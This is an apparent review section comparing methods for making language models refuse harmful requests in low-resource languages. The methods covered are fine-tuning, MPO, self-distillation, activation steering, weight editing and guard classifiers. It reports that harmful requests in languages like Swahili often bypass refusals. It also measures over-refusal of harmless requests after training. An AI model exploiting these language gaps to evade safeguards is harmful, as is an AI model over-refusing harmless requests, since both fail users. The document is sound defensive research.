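### How teams make multilingual safety data

Most teams start with English data and machine-translate it, which is fairly cheap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having GPT-4o write safe replies to its training requests in four languages at about $650. Many training methods also need an unsafe reply to each request, which brings the total to $1,200. If that covers all 2,800 source requests in each language, a pair of replies costs about 11 cents. The total excludes the cost of the requests, which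 come from XSafety, a collection that professional translators proofread twice.

Translation quality is a bigger obstacle than price. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, pairing it with a refusal teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which requests combining several harms often changed meaning in translation. They also describe a project in Singapore that had to develop a translation method so that toxic Singlish, the local form of English, stayed toxic when translated.

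Careful filtering can make up for having less data. In a study of Hindi that the review describes, 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, though for alignment in general and not only for safety. Other teams involve local people. CultureGuard used language models to write culturally specific examples in the target languages, filtered them with a classifier and asked native speakers to validate the results. It then trained a separate classifier on the resulting 386,000 examples in nine languages.

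The source of the safe replies matters too. After one group trained smaller open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, jailbreaks succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the increase to o1-mini's ambiguous replies to borderline requests, and report that filtering out those replies made it smaller.

### Early results with Llama 2

The first careful test of multilingual safety training was discouraging. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an Anthropic safety dataset and used it to train Llama 2 7B in ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

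The study compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate safe replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to score replies, then trains the chat model to produce replies that score well. The table gives harmful replies as a share of all harmful replies and refusals, leaving out irrelevant replies.

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
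|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat training | 35.6% | 57.0% |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and 10 in low-resource ones. (The paper gives 23 points for high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.) RLHF hardly helped in low-resource languages because the chat model was learning from nearly random scores. The reward model picked the better of two replies only 49.4% of the time in those languages.

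Shen and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 saw too little low-resource text in pretraining to learn from the safety examples in those languages. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, and the safety data was balanced between them. Their only direct test of this explanation used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points, so the test doesn't support their explanation.

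The harmful rates are not very reliable because they are based only on replies that were relevant to the request. After SFT, only 28% of replies in low-resource languages were relevant.

### Ordinary training on newer models

Later work only partly supports this pessimism. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 pairs of safe and unsafe replies in each of seven languages, including Bengali and Swahili. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) They compared their own method, MPO, with SFT and with DPO, the preference training that Li and colleagues used to reduce toxic text. The table gives compliance rates on two sets of harmful requests, where irrelevant replies are counted as compliance.

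| Training | Bengali, MultiJail | Bengali, AdvBench-X | Swahili, MultiJail | Swahili, AdvBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.5% | 40.1% | 37.8% | 48.6% |
| SFT | 31.8% | 18.2% | 39.4% | 17.3% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 8.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% |
| MPO | 12.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% |

SFT and DPO helped with Bengali on both AdvBench-X and MultiJail. In Swahili, they cut compliance by more than half on AdvBench-X but made almost no difference on MultiJail. The model may have learned to recognise the blunt requests typical of AdvBench without learning much about harm in general.

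Pretraining could still explain why Llama 3.1 benefited more than Llama 2. Its representations of other languages are much closer to English than Llama 2's are, as the alignment scores from Kargaran and colleagues showed. But the two experiments also used different languages, data and scoring, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Matching the English reward gap

MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimisation. It uses a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one:

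reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe reply − average log-probability per token of the unsafe reply

In Llama 3.1, the average per-token gap in log-probability between the safe and unsafe replies was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe reply was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as one of the unsafe reply in English, and 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. Averaging per token matters because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long.

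For each pair of replies, MPO trains the model to reduce

(β × reward gap in Swahili − reward gap in English)²

where β is a fixed scaling factor and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. A second term penalises changes in the activation at the last token of English prompts, so that the model doesn't lose its abilities in English.

On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama 3.1's compliance in Swahili to 10.8% and in English to 2.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 23 points to 9. The method did less for Gemma-2-9B, where the gap between Bengali and English fell only from 18 points to 16.

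Using the English gaps as the target seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each one with the constant 1.58, safety improved only a little. When they used the Swahili gap instead, compliance in Swahili rose to 81.9%.

These results mostly concern behaviour. The reward gap measures the probabilities of replies, so a larger gap in Swahili doesn't show that harmful and harmless requests lie farther apart inside the model. Zhao and colleagues also plot the activations and see a clearer distinction between safe and unsafe replies in Swahili after training. But a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, and this one compares replies, whereas the studies of harm detection compare requests. Zhao and colleagues also report that MPO did better than two methods that bring the representations of different languages closer together, which weakly suggests that making a language's representations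 more similar to those of English isn't enough to make the model safe in that language.

### Consistency across languages

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that acts directly on a model's representations. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the model's vectors for different languages to point in the same direction. It uses English replies but needs none in the target languages. The review reports better transfer across languages and tasks.

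This is designed to change the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. If a harmful request has nearly parallel vectors in English and Swahili, whatever triggers refusal in English should also respond to the Swahili version. But the Swahili request's vector could become more similar to the English one without becoming easier to tell apart from the vectors of harmless Swahili requests.

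### Self-distillation

Qin and colleagues need no written replies at all. Their method, multilingual self-distillation, uses one model in two roles:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. One of the two writes a reply. In the "on-policy" version it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
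4. At each token of that reply, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's.

The idea is that the teacher refuses because it has the English text, and the student learns to give the same answer without it. Not every token matters equally for this, so the method weights them:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

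Suppose the teacher's confidence is 0.9. The weight is 0.72 if the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, but only 0.045 if the student already gives that token 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on points where the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. The weighting helps modestly, as on-policy training left Llama-3-8B with an average compliance rate on MultiJail of 2.0% with the weighting and 3.3% without it.

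Qin and colleagues trained four models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali requests and tested them in ten languages. This training included no safety examples in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili or Javanese. The comparison included SFT, six preference methods such as DPO, MPO, and SDRRL, which trains on translations of the model's own English answers. It also included prompting the model to check its replies and steering it along the refusal direction. The next table gives compliance rates on MultiJail for Swahili and Javanese, with the on-policy version in the last column.

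| Model | Language | Before | SFT | DPO | MPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 53.3% | 14.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Javanese | 39.4% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Swahili | 32.1% | 94.9% | 24.4% | 26.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Javanese | 9.5% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.5% | 56.5% | 33.3% |
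| Qwen2.5-7B | Javanese | 15.6% | 14.3% | 6.7% | 31.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 94.9% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 16.8% |

Llama-3-8B gives the clearest result. Its gap between Swahili and English fell from 67 points to less than 4, although the training included no Swahili. Results were similar in a second test on 500 requests from another collection, where compliance in Swahili fell from 65.2% to 2.8%.

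MPO looks weaker here than in the original paper. On Llama-3-8B it even raised compliance in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%, although Bengali was one of the training languages. Less careful tuning of a rival method could explain the difference, though Qin and colleagues say they searched the same range of settings for every method. MPO's benefits may also depend on the model and the data.

The ranking of methods also depends partly on which model judges the responses. For Qwen3-8B on the second test, with GPT-4o as the judge, average compliance was 7.6% after on-policy self-distillation and 9.1% after SDRRL. The difference was 0.4 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 0.1 points with GLM-5.2. Under all three judges, both methods greatly reduced compliance from the original model's 17% to 22%.

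As the teacher, Llama-3-8B had the English version of each request and an instruction to reason in English. It complied with 3.8% of MultiJail requests on average, compared with 21.2% without these additions, so it could evidently already refuse when it had the English text. But the English text helps the model both understand a request and recognise its harm, so we can't tell from this result which of the two was missing.

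The improvement in Swahili after training in Bengali would make sense if the two languages share a representation of harm and training strengthened the link between that representation and refusal. Qin and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't measure activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They measured the distance between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. In the six languages without training data, this distance shrank by 30% in Llama-3-8B and 33% in Qwen3-8B. A general tendency to refuse could also produce this change in output.

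### Invalid replies

Qwen3-8B still had a compliance rate of 67.6% in Swahili after training, but few of those replies were dangerous. Qin and colleagues count both unsafe and invalid replies as compliance, where invalid means irrelevant or not natural language. For the two Qwen models, they break down the Swahili rates on MultiJail:

| Model | Version | Invalid | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | on-policy | 27.6% | 5.7% |
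| Qwen2.5-7B | off-policy | 39.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | on-policy | 61.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | off-policy | 57.1% | 6.7% |

The paper concludes that the remaining problem is mostly Qwen's poor Swahili. But it doesn't give the same breakdown for the original models, so we can't tell how much safer training made them. If most of Qwen3-8B's original replies in Swahili were already garbled, the share of unsafe ones may hardly have changed. The paper reports that invalid replies are negligible for the other models and languages, which makes the result for Llama-3-8B more convincing.

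One published example shows how the two problems can combine. The original Qwen3-8B mistook a Swahili request about sexual exploitation for a question about wedding money, then kept repeating the same phrase. After self-distillation, its English reasoning identified the request correctly and treated it as harmful, but its Swahili reply was still nonsense, so the user didn't get an understandable refusal. The original model had misunderstood the request, and training seems to have helped with that too.

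### General ability and over-refusal

A model can also become safer by losing the ability to give useful answers. Qin and colleagues tested their models on a translated knowledge exam, where guessing would again score about 25%. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy.

| Training | Average of 15 languages | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.2% | 36.4% | 30.6% |
| SFT | 17.7% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
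| DPO | 41.5% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| MPO | 47.9% | 35.9% | 30.2% |
| Self-distillation (on-policy) | 48.2% | 36.3% | 30.5% |

DPO lowered the model's score by less than 1 point in English but by 19 in Swahili and 18 in Yoruba, neither of which was a training language. Scores so far below 25% mean the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused or produced nonsense. Some of the apparent safety gains from SFT and DPO may therefore come from damage to the model. MPO and self-distillation avoided this. Zhao and colleagues also found little loss from MPO in their own tests of conversation, knowledge and maths.

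After self-distillation, Llama-3-8B still solved 29.2% of maths problems in Swahili, compared with 30.4% before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything in Swahili. The exam results don't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, which solved none of the maths problems before or after training and scored little better than chance on the knowledge exam. Its 3.2% compliance rate in Swahili could mean that it now recognises harm, or that it refuses most things in a language it handles very poorly.

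Exam questions also don't sound dangerous, so a model could answer them all and still refuse harmless requests that do, such as how to kill weeds. The main risk of training on so many harmful requests is that a model learns to refuse anything that resembles them. Qin and colleagues refer to tests with harmless requests but give no results, so we can't calculate selectivity. The fall in compliance from 69.5% to 4.1% is impressive, but it would be much less so if the refusal rate on harmless Swahili requests had also gone up.

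### When training weakens safety elsewhere

Safety training in some languages can make a model less safe in others. When Qin and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, compliance fell from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali, which was in the fine-tuning data. But compliance rose from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili and from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai, neither of which was in that data. The published rates count invalid replies as well as compliance, so some of the new failures may be invalid replies.

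Lemofouet and colleagues cite Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. If a developer adapts an open model to a language such as Hausa, the training could help the model recognise harmful requests by improving its Hausa, but it could also undo some of what the model had learned about refusing them. The developer would need to test refusals afterwards, including in languages that the new data didn't cover.

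### Which languages have researchers tried?

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 papers selected from about 1,500. They sort the remedies into three groups: better data, new training objectives and direct changes to a model's internals. Much of the data work they describe covers Singlish or Asian languages such as Hindi, Thai and Tibetan. For African languages they mostly list benchmarks, and they say there is poor evidence that training methods work in those languages.

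MPO and self-distillation were each tested for safety in only one African language, Swahili. Neither study tested refusals in Yoruba, Amharic or Hausa, so we don't know whether the gains extend to languages with even less training text. Both studies call Bengali low-resource, but a model isn't always less safe in Bengali than in a higher-resource language. Before any extra training, Llama-3-8B complied with 14.0% of harmful MultiJail requests in Bengali and 22.5% in Italian.

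The developers of the underlying models have disclosed little about their multilingual safety training. Shen and colleagues note that Meta didn't reveal which languages its safety data for Llama 2 covered. Zhao and colleagues say that the developers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 treat all six of MPO's target languages as out of scope and leave further safety work to whoever deploys the models. This is plausible for Swahili but hard to believe for Chinese in Qwen2.5, since Zhao and colleagues also call Chinese one of that model's two dominant languages.

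Disclosing how many safety examples a model was trained on in each language would help to explain the gap as well as close it. For example, if Meta gave Llama 3 no safety examples in Swahili, the model's failures in Swahili show how poorly English safety training transfers, but if Meta gave it thousands, they show that even direct training can fail.

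## Can the gap be closed without retraining the whole model?

Multilingual safety training takes hardware and suitable requests in several languages. A group that only wants Llama to refuse harmful requests in Khmer has options that take fewer resources. It could adjust the activations while the model runs, change a small part of the weights, or screen requests with a separate classifier.

### Steering only the requests that look harmful

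Adding the harmfulness direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too. Aziz and colleagues therefore train a classifier to decide which requests should receive it. For Khmer, their method works as follows:

1. They compute one harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, at the layer where ablation reduced refusals most.
2. They take the ten-dimensional subspace that these directions span and describe each request by its ten coordinates there, instead of by thousands of numbers.
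3. They fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a score. The training data are 4,000 requests in the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in Khmer.
4. They set the threshold on this score that gives the best F1.
5. When a new Khmer request arrives, they add the pooled high-resource direction if the score is above the threshold and ablate that direction if it isn't.

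The model's weights stay fixed. Ten directions can span at most ten dimensions, so the ten-dimensional subspace preserves them all, and the classifier in effect weighs ten harmfulness scores, one per language. Using ten dimensions instead of one raises F1 only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.810, averaged over the three models and different numbers of examples.

The ablation step is meant to prevent needless refusals, but if the classifier misses a harmful request, ablation removes the signal that might have led the model to refuse. This probably explains why Llama's refusal rate on harmful Khmer requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3% when the method used no low-resource examples. With the 64 Khmer examples, the rate rose to 58.2%.

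### Comparison with CAST and AdaSteer

Aziz and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. CAST, or conditional activation steering, steers the model when a request's activation has a high enough cosine similarity with a "condition" vector. AdaSteer combines a rejection direction with a harmfulness direction and calculates how much of both to add for each request. All three methods received the same high-resource data and the same 64 examples in each target language. The table gives selectivity in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The last column gives the unsteered models' selectivity in high-resource languages.

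| Model | Unsteered | CAST | AdaSteer | Aziz and colleagues | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 42.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 79.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 41.5 | 82.9 |
| Average | 34.0 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 54.5 | 86.8 |

CAST averages 33.6, which is higher than AdaSteer's 6.8 but no better than the 34.0 the models reach without steering. It raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests by about 8 points each, so it does not make the models more selective.

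AdaSteer's poor result is partly due to the adaptation. With the training data each method's developers used, selectivity averages 29.4 for AdaSteer and 30.9 for CAST, which is still worse than leaving the models unmodified.

The new method closes about 39% of the gap in selectivity between low- and high-resource languages. It closes 60% of the gap for Gemma, 39% for Qwen and 26% for Llama. The method also makes Qwen refuse more harmless requests, 20.2% compared with 13.5% before. In Yoruba, Qwen refuses nearly half of them.

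Selectivity also gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, although most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. At the average rates, the method would block about 23 more harmful requests and refuse about 280 more harmless ones, or about 12 for each additional harmful request it blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the harmful requests are. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce needless refusals, but the method would then miss more harmful requests.

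Aziz and colleagues find almost no change in exam scores after steering, but this is only weak evidence that the method does no damage, because most of the scores were already near chance. The method adds 0.7% to 2.2% to the time a model takes to write a reply, compared with 3% to 14% for CAST and 9% to 10% for AdaSteer.

### Why some requests stay unrefused

To see which part of the method limits each model in low-resource languages, we can separate the classifier's decisions from the effect of adding the direction:

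| Model | Harmful requests the classifier catches | Share of those the model then refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 61% |

In Gemma, adding the direction nearly always works, so a better classifier would fix most of the remaining failures. In Qwen, even a perfect classifier would probably leave about 30% of harmful requests unrefused. Burmese is an exception, because the classifier missed 89% of the Burmese requests that Qwen still didn't refuse. Llama needs both a better classifier and a more effective intervention.

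A test on IndoSafety, the benchmark in Indonesian and related languages, supports this. Aziz and colleagues added the direction to every harmful prompt to simulate a perfect classifier. Gemma refused 92.7% of the prompts, Qwen 71.5% and Llama 62.4%. When they added the direction just to the prompts that the real classifier flagged, the rates were only 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

It isn't clear why the addition works so much better in Gemma. Gemma already refused 70% of harmful low-resource requests without steering, compared with 29% for Qwen, so its later layers may be better at turning the signal into a refusal in these languages. The amount added is based on scores in high-resource languages and may also be wrong for Qwen. Tuning it for each language might help but would require more data in that language.

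### Clamping every request

Latent Space Refusal Anchoring, the method that Faruna tested in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, needs neither a classifier nor labelled examples in the target language. It takes the refusal direction from English prompts and clamps activations along it, which means forcing every request to the same position:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + m r̂

where m is the fixed position. Once every request has the same score, the direction can no longer help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model still answers harmless requests, it must be relying on information elsewhere in the activation.

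Refusal of harmful requests improved in all four languages. Faruna's measure of damage on harmless requests, where 1 means the model refuses them all, stayed below 0.08 in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but reached 1 in Llama-3-8B. A second version, which replaces the English direction with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, changed the model's output probabilities 3.5 to 7 times less and did not make Llama refuse every harmless request.

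These results are hard to compare with those of Aziz and colleagues. Faruna reports an 11% refusal rate in Arabic for Qwen2.5-7B before steering, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused 82.5% of harmful Arabic requests. The prompts or the scoring must differ a great deal. Faruna's annotator also found that most apparent refusals in the smaller models weren't objections to harm.

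### Editing the weights of safety neurons

Steering requires extra code to change the activations on every request. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead changes the weights once, after which the model runs as normal.

Liang and colleagues begin by looking for "safety neurons", units in the MLPs that are much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. High-resource languages share many of these neurons with each other, while low-resource languages share fewer. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but the effect varied a lot. They think it varied because amplification strengthens a low-resource language's pattern of activity without making it more like the English one.

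Their edit tries to correct the pattern. They run harmful requests through the model in, say, Bengali and in English, and record how far the safety neurons' activations in Bengali fall short of the English ones. They then look for a change in the neurons' incoming weights, ΔW, that minimises

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + μ ‖ΔW‖²

Here X_harmful and X_harmless contain the inputs that reach the neurons on harmful and harmless requests, and D contains the shortfalls. The first term is small if the edit makes up the shortfalls, the second if the edit barely changes the neurons' response to harmless requests, and the third if the edit is small. The constants γ and μ weight the last two terms. Liang and colleagues also restrict ΔW to a low rank, so it can act along only a few directions. The problem has an exact solution, so they can calculate the edit in one pass instead of training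 the model.

As a toy example, suppose a safety neuron receives two inputs, and its activation on a harmful Bengali request is 3 too low. The inputs are (3, 1) for that request and (1, −3) for a harmless one. Adding (0.9, 0.3) to the neuron's weights raises its activation on the harmful request by 2.7 + 0.3 = 3 and leaves its activation on the harmless one unchanged, because 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose the harmless request has inputs (2, 1), much closer to the harmful ones. The only change that still gives 3 and 0 is (3, −6), which is seven times as large and could disrupt the neuron's response to many other inputs. The third term would rule out such a large edit, so the method would have to correct less of the shortfall or disturb harmless requests. Editing weights this way should therefore work poorly in languages where the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests.

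The next table gives the number of unsafe replies to 313 harmful requests before and after the edit. Liang and colleagues translated the requests by machine and used Qwen3Guard to judge the replies.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Thai | 22 | 4 | 27 | 12 |
| Japanese | 79 | 34 | 39 | 9 |
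| Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 48 | 24 |
| Bengali | 110 | 65 | 98 | 60 |

The edit reduces unsafe replies in most cases, but it helps least where the models were least safe. In Qwen2.5-7B, it removes 81% of unsafe replies in English but only 39% in Bengali. In Llama, unsafe replies in Hebrew increase by seven, which could be noise. MPO, the training method from the previous section, works better than the edit in Qwen2.5-7B, leaving 25 unsafe replies in Bengali when used alone and 11 when combined with the edit.

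None of the languages is among the six that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource, so the edit's effect in a language like Yoruba is unknown. The scoring counts only replies that Qwen3Guard flags as unsafe, so broken replies would look like an improvement. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes this problem in African languages, where poor writing can pass for a refusal. Scores in maths and general knowledge mostly held up after the edit, but Liang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests. The harmless examples used to preserve ordinary behaviour are reasoning questions, so they may not preserve how the models respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

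### Training a small part of the model

Other groups train only a small part of the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) look for "safety pathways", chains of safety neurons in neighbouring layers that fire together or influence each other. They train only the neurons on the English pathways, less than 1% of the weights, using harmful requests and safe replies in English and in translation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut compliance with harmful Swahili requests on AdvBench-x from 48.6% to 1.4%.

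The choice of neurons may not explain most of the improvement. Across 12 languages, training the pathways cut Llama's compliance on this benchmark from 20.9% to 0.9%, while training a random set of neurons of the same size cut it to 1.6%. The pathways mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where training them cut compliance on MultiJail from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training a random set cut it only to 26.9%.

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) select the neurons that rank among the 5,000 most safety-related in all six languages they examined, about 0.15% of the total in Llama. They then train small add-on matrices that can change only these neurons' outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests in Bengali fell from 72.9% to 2.5%. The starting rate is doubtful, since Miao and colleagues report 40.1% for the same model, language and benchmark. Despite this difference, the two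 papers print identical results for DPO and MPO, so the comparison in *Safety Kernel* may combine figures from different evaluations.

Restricting the training seems to protect other abilities. Llama's score on multilingual maths problems fell from 47.0% to 46.1% with training restricted to the kernel, and to 38.1% with the same kind of training without the restriction.

*Soteria* (2025) modifies attention instead of the MLPs. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it finds the attention heads (the separate units within each attention layer) that contribute most to harmful replies in each language, and changes only those. This reduced unsafe replies in all the models tested, including in low-resource languages.

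### Classifiers that read the model's activations

A separate classifier can block a harmful request before the model answers it, so the model doesn't have to refuse. OMNIGuard, which Sahil Verma and colleagues published in 2025 as MULTIGUARD, classifies requests using the activations of the model it protects. (This is not the Verma who compared models before and after chat training.) OMNIGuard uses translated sentences to find the layer whose representations are most alike across languages. It then averages the activations at that layer over all the tokens of a request and trains a classifier on the averages.

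A classifier that uses the model's own activations saves computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway. If it is trained on English, it can also work in Thai if harmful requests in both languages have similar activations. But the method depends on this similarity, which is weak in low-resource languages. If harmful Yoruba requests have activations like those of harmless English ones, the classifier will let them through.

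The classifier will also tend to miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model answers 56% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 17% of harmful requests would get past both. If the classifier missed only requests that the model also answers, 30% would get past both, and the model's refusals would add no protection.

A classifier can work even when refusal is weak, as Qwen's high detection rate for harmful Amharic requests showed. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier of the same general kind, and it caught far more harmful requests in Gemma than in Llama. Llama also has lower alignment scores from Kargaran and colleagues, though two models are too few to establish a link. When Aziz and colleagues trained OMNIGuard on the same languages and examples, it generally did no better than their simpler classifier.

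### Classifiers that read the text

PolyGuard (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) classifies the text directly, so it doesn't depend on how the protected model represents Yoruba. But it still has to process Yoruba itself, and Yoruba isn't one of the 17 languages it supports.

Extending such classifiers usually takes a lot of data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, which was trained on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages. It blocked harmful requests in Southeast Asian languages far more often than LlamaGuard, a mainly English classifier. Another classifier, ConsistentGuard, learned to write out its reasoning and outperformed larger classifiers with only 1,000 training examples.

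Suitable training may matter more than model size. *AfriGuard* adapts a 270-million-parameter model, already trained on African languages, to detect unsafe text in ten of them. The model still does better in English than in the African languages, so using a separate model to detect unsafe text doesn't remove the language gap.

A developer could also translate each request into English and use an English classifier. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues (2025), who found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Translation systems have often been trained on more text in these languages than safety classifiers have. But translation adds a delay, and a bad translation can remove the harmful part of a request. This approach also wouldn't catch the unsafe Hausa advice about local products if the English classifier didn't recognize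 those products as toxic.

This approach probably looks more effective on machine-translated benchmarks than it is, because translating the requests back into English mostly undoes the first translation. Requests that Yoruba speakers wrote themselves, with slang, spelling mistakes or a mixture of languages, would be a harder test.

### Data, access and over-refusal

The table compares what each approach needs and what is known about its effect on harmless requests. Internal access means being able to read or change the model's activations or weights.

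| Approach | Data in the target language | Internal access | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Aziz and colleagues | 64 labelled requests | yes | 9.9% before, 12.7% after |
| Clamping, Faruna | none | yes | depends on the model, up to 100% |
| Weight editing, Liang and colleagues | translated requests | yes | not reported |
| Pathway training, Miao and colleagues | translated requests and safe replies | yes | Llama 6.4% before, 4.0% after; Qwen3 1.6% before, 5.6% after |
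| Kernel training, Xie and colleagues | none for some languages | yes | not reported |
| Classifier on activations | none, but examples help | yes | depends on the threshold |
| Multilingual text classifier | usually thousands of examples | no | depends on the threshold |
| Translation, then an English classifier | none, if a translator exists | no | depends on the threshold and translation |

The figures for harmless requests aren't comparable. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions in the six low-resource languages. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and didn't break down the results by language, so there could be many needless refusals in Swahili even if the average is low.

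A method that needs no data in the target language still has to be tested in that language, so this advantage is also smaller than it seems. Such a method can fail badly, as clamping did in Llama-3-8B. For steering, the speakers who write the 64 examples could also write a larger test set. Pathway training seems to have a greater need for translated safe replies. When Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on English alone, average compliance on MultiJail rose from 15.2% to 23.4%.

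For large deployed models, the main practical difference is access, since a company can steer or edit its own model but a developer who uses it only through an online service can't. Aziz and colleagues describe their interventions as diagnostic tools, not safeguards for closed models. The largest models in the studies by Aziz, Miao, Xie and their colleagues have 9 billion parameters, and the largest in the study by Liang and colleagues has 7 billion. Faruna includes a model with 70 billion, but that model is still open.

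Text classifiers avoid this problem because they work with any model. Lemofouet and colleagues report that LionGuard 2, a small classifier built for Singapore's mix of languages, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its developers trained it on local examples of harm and found that adding crudely translated data made it worse.
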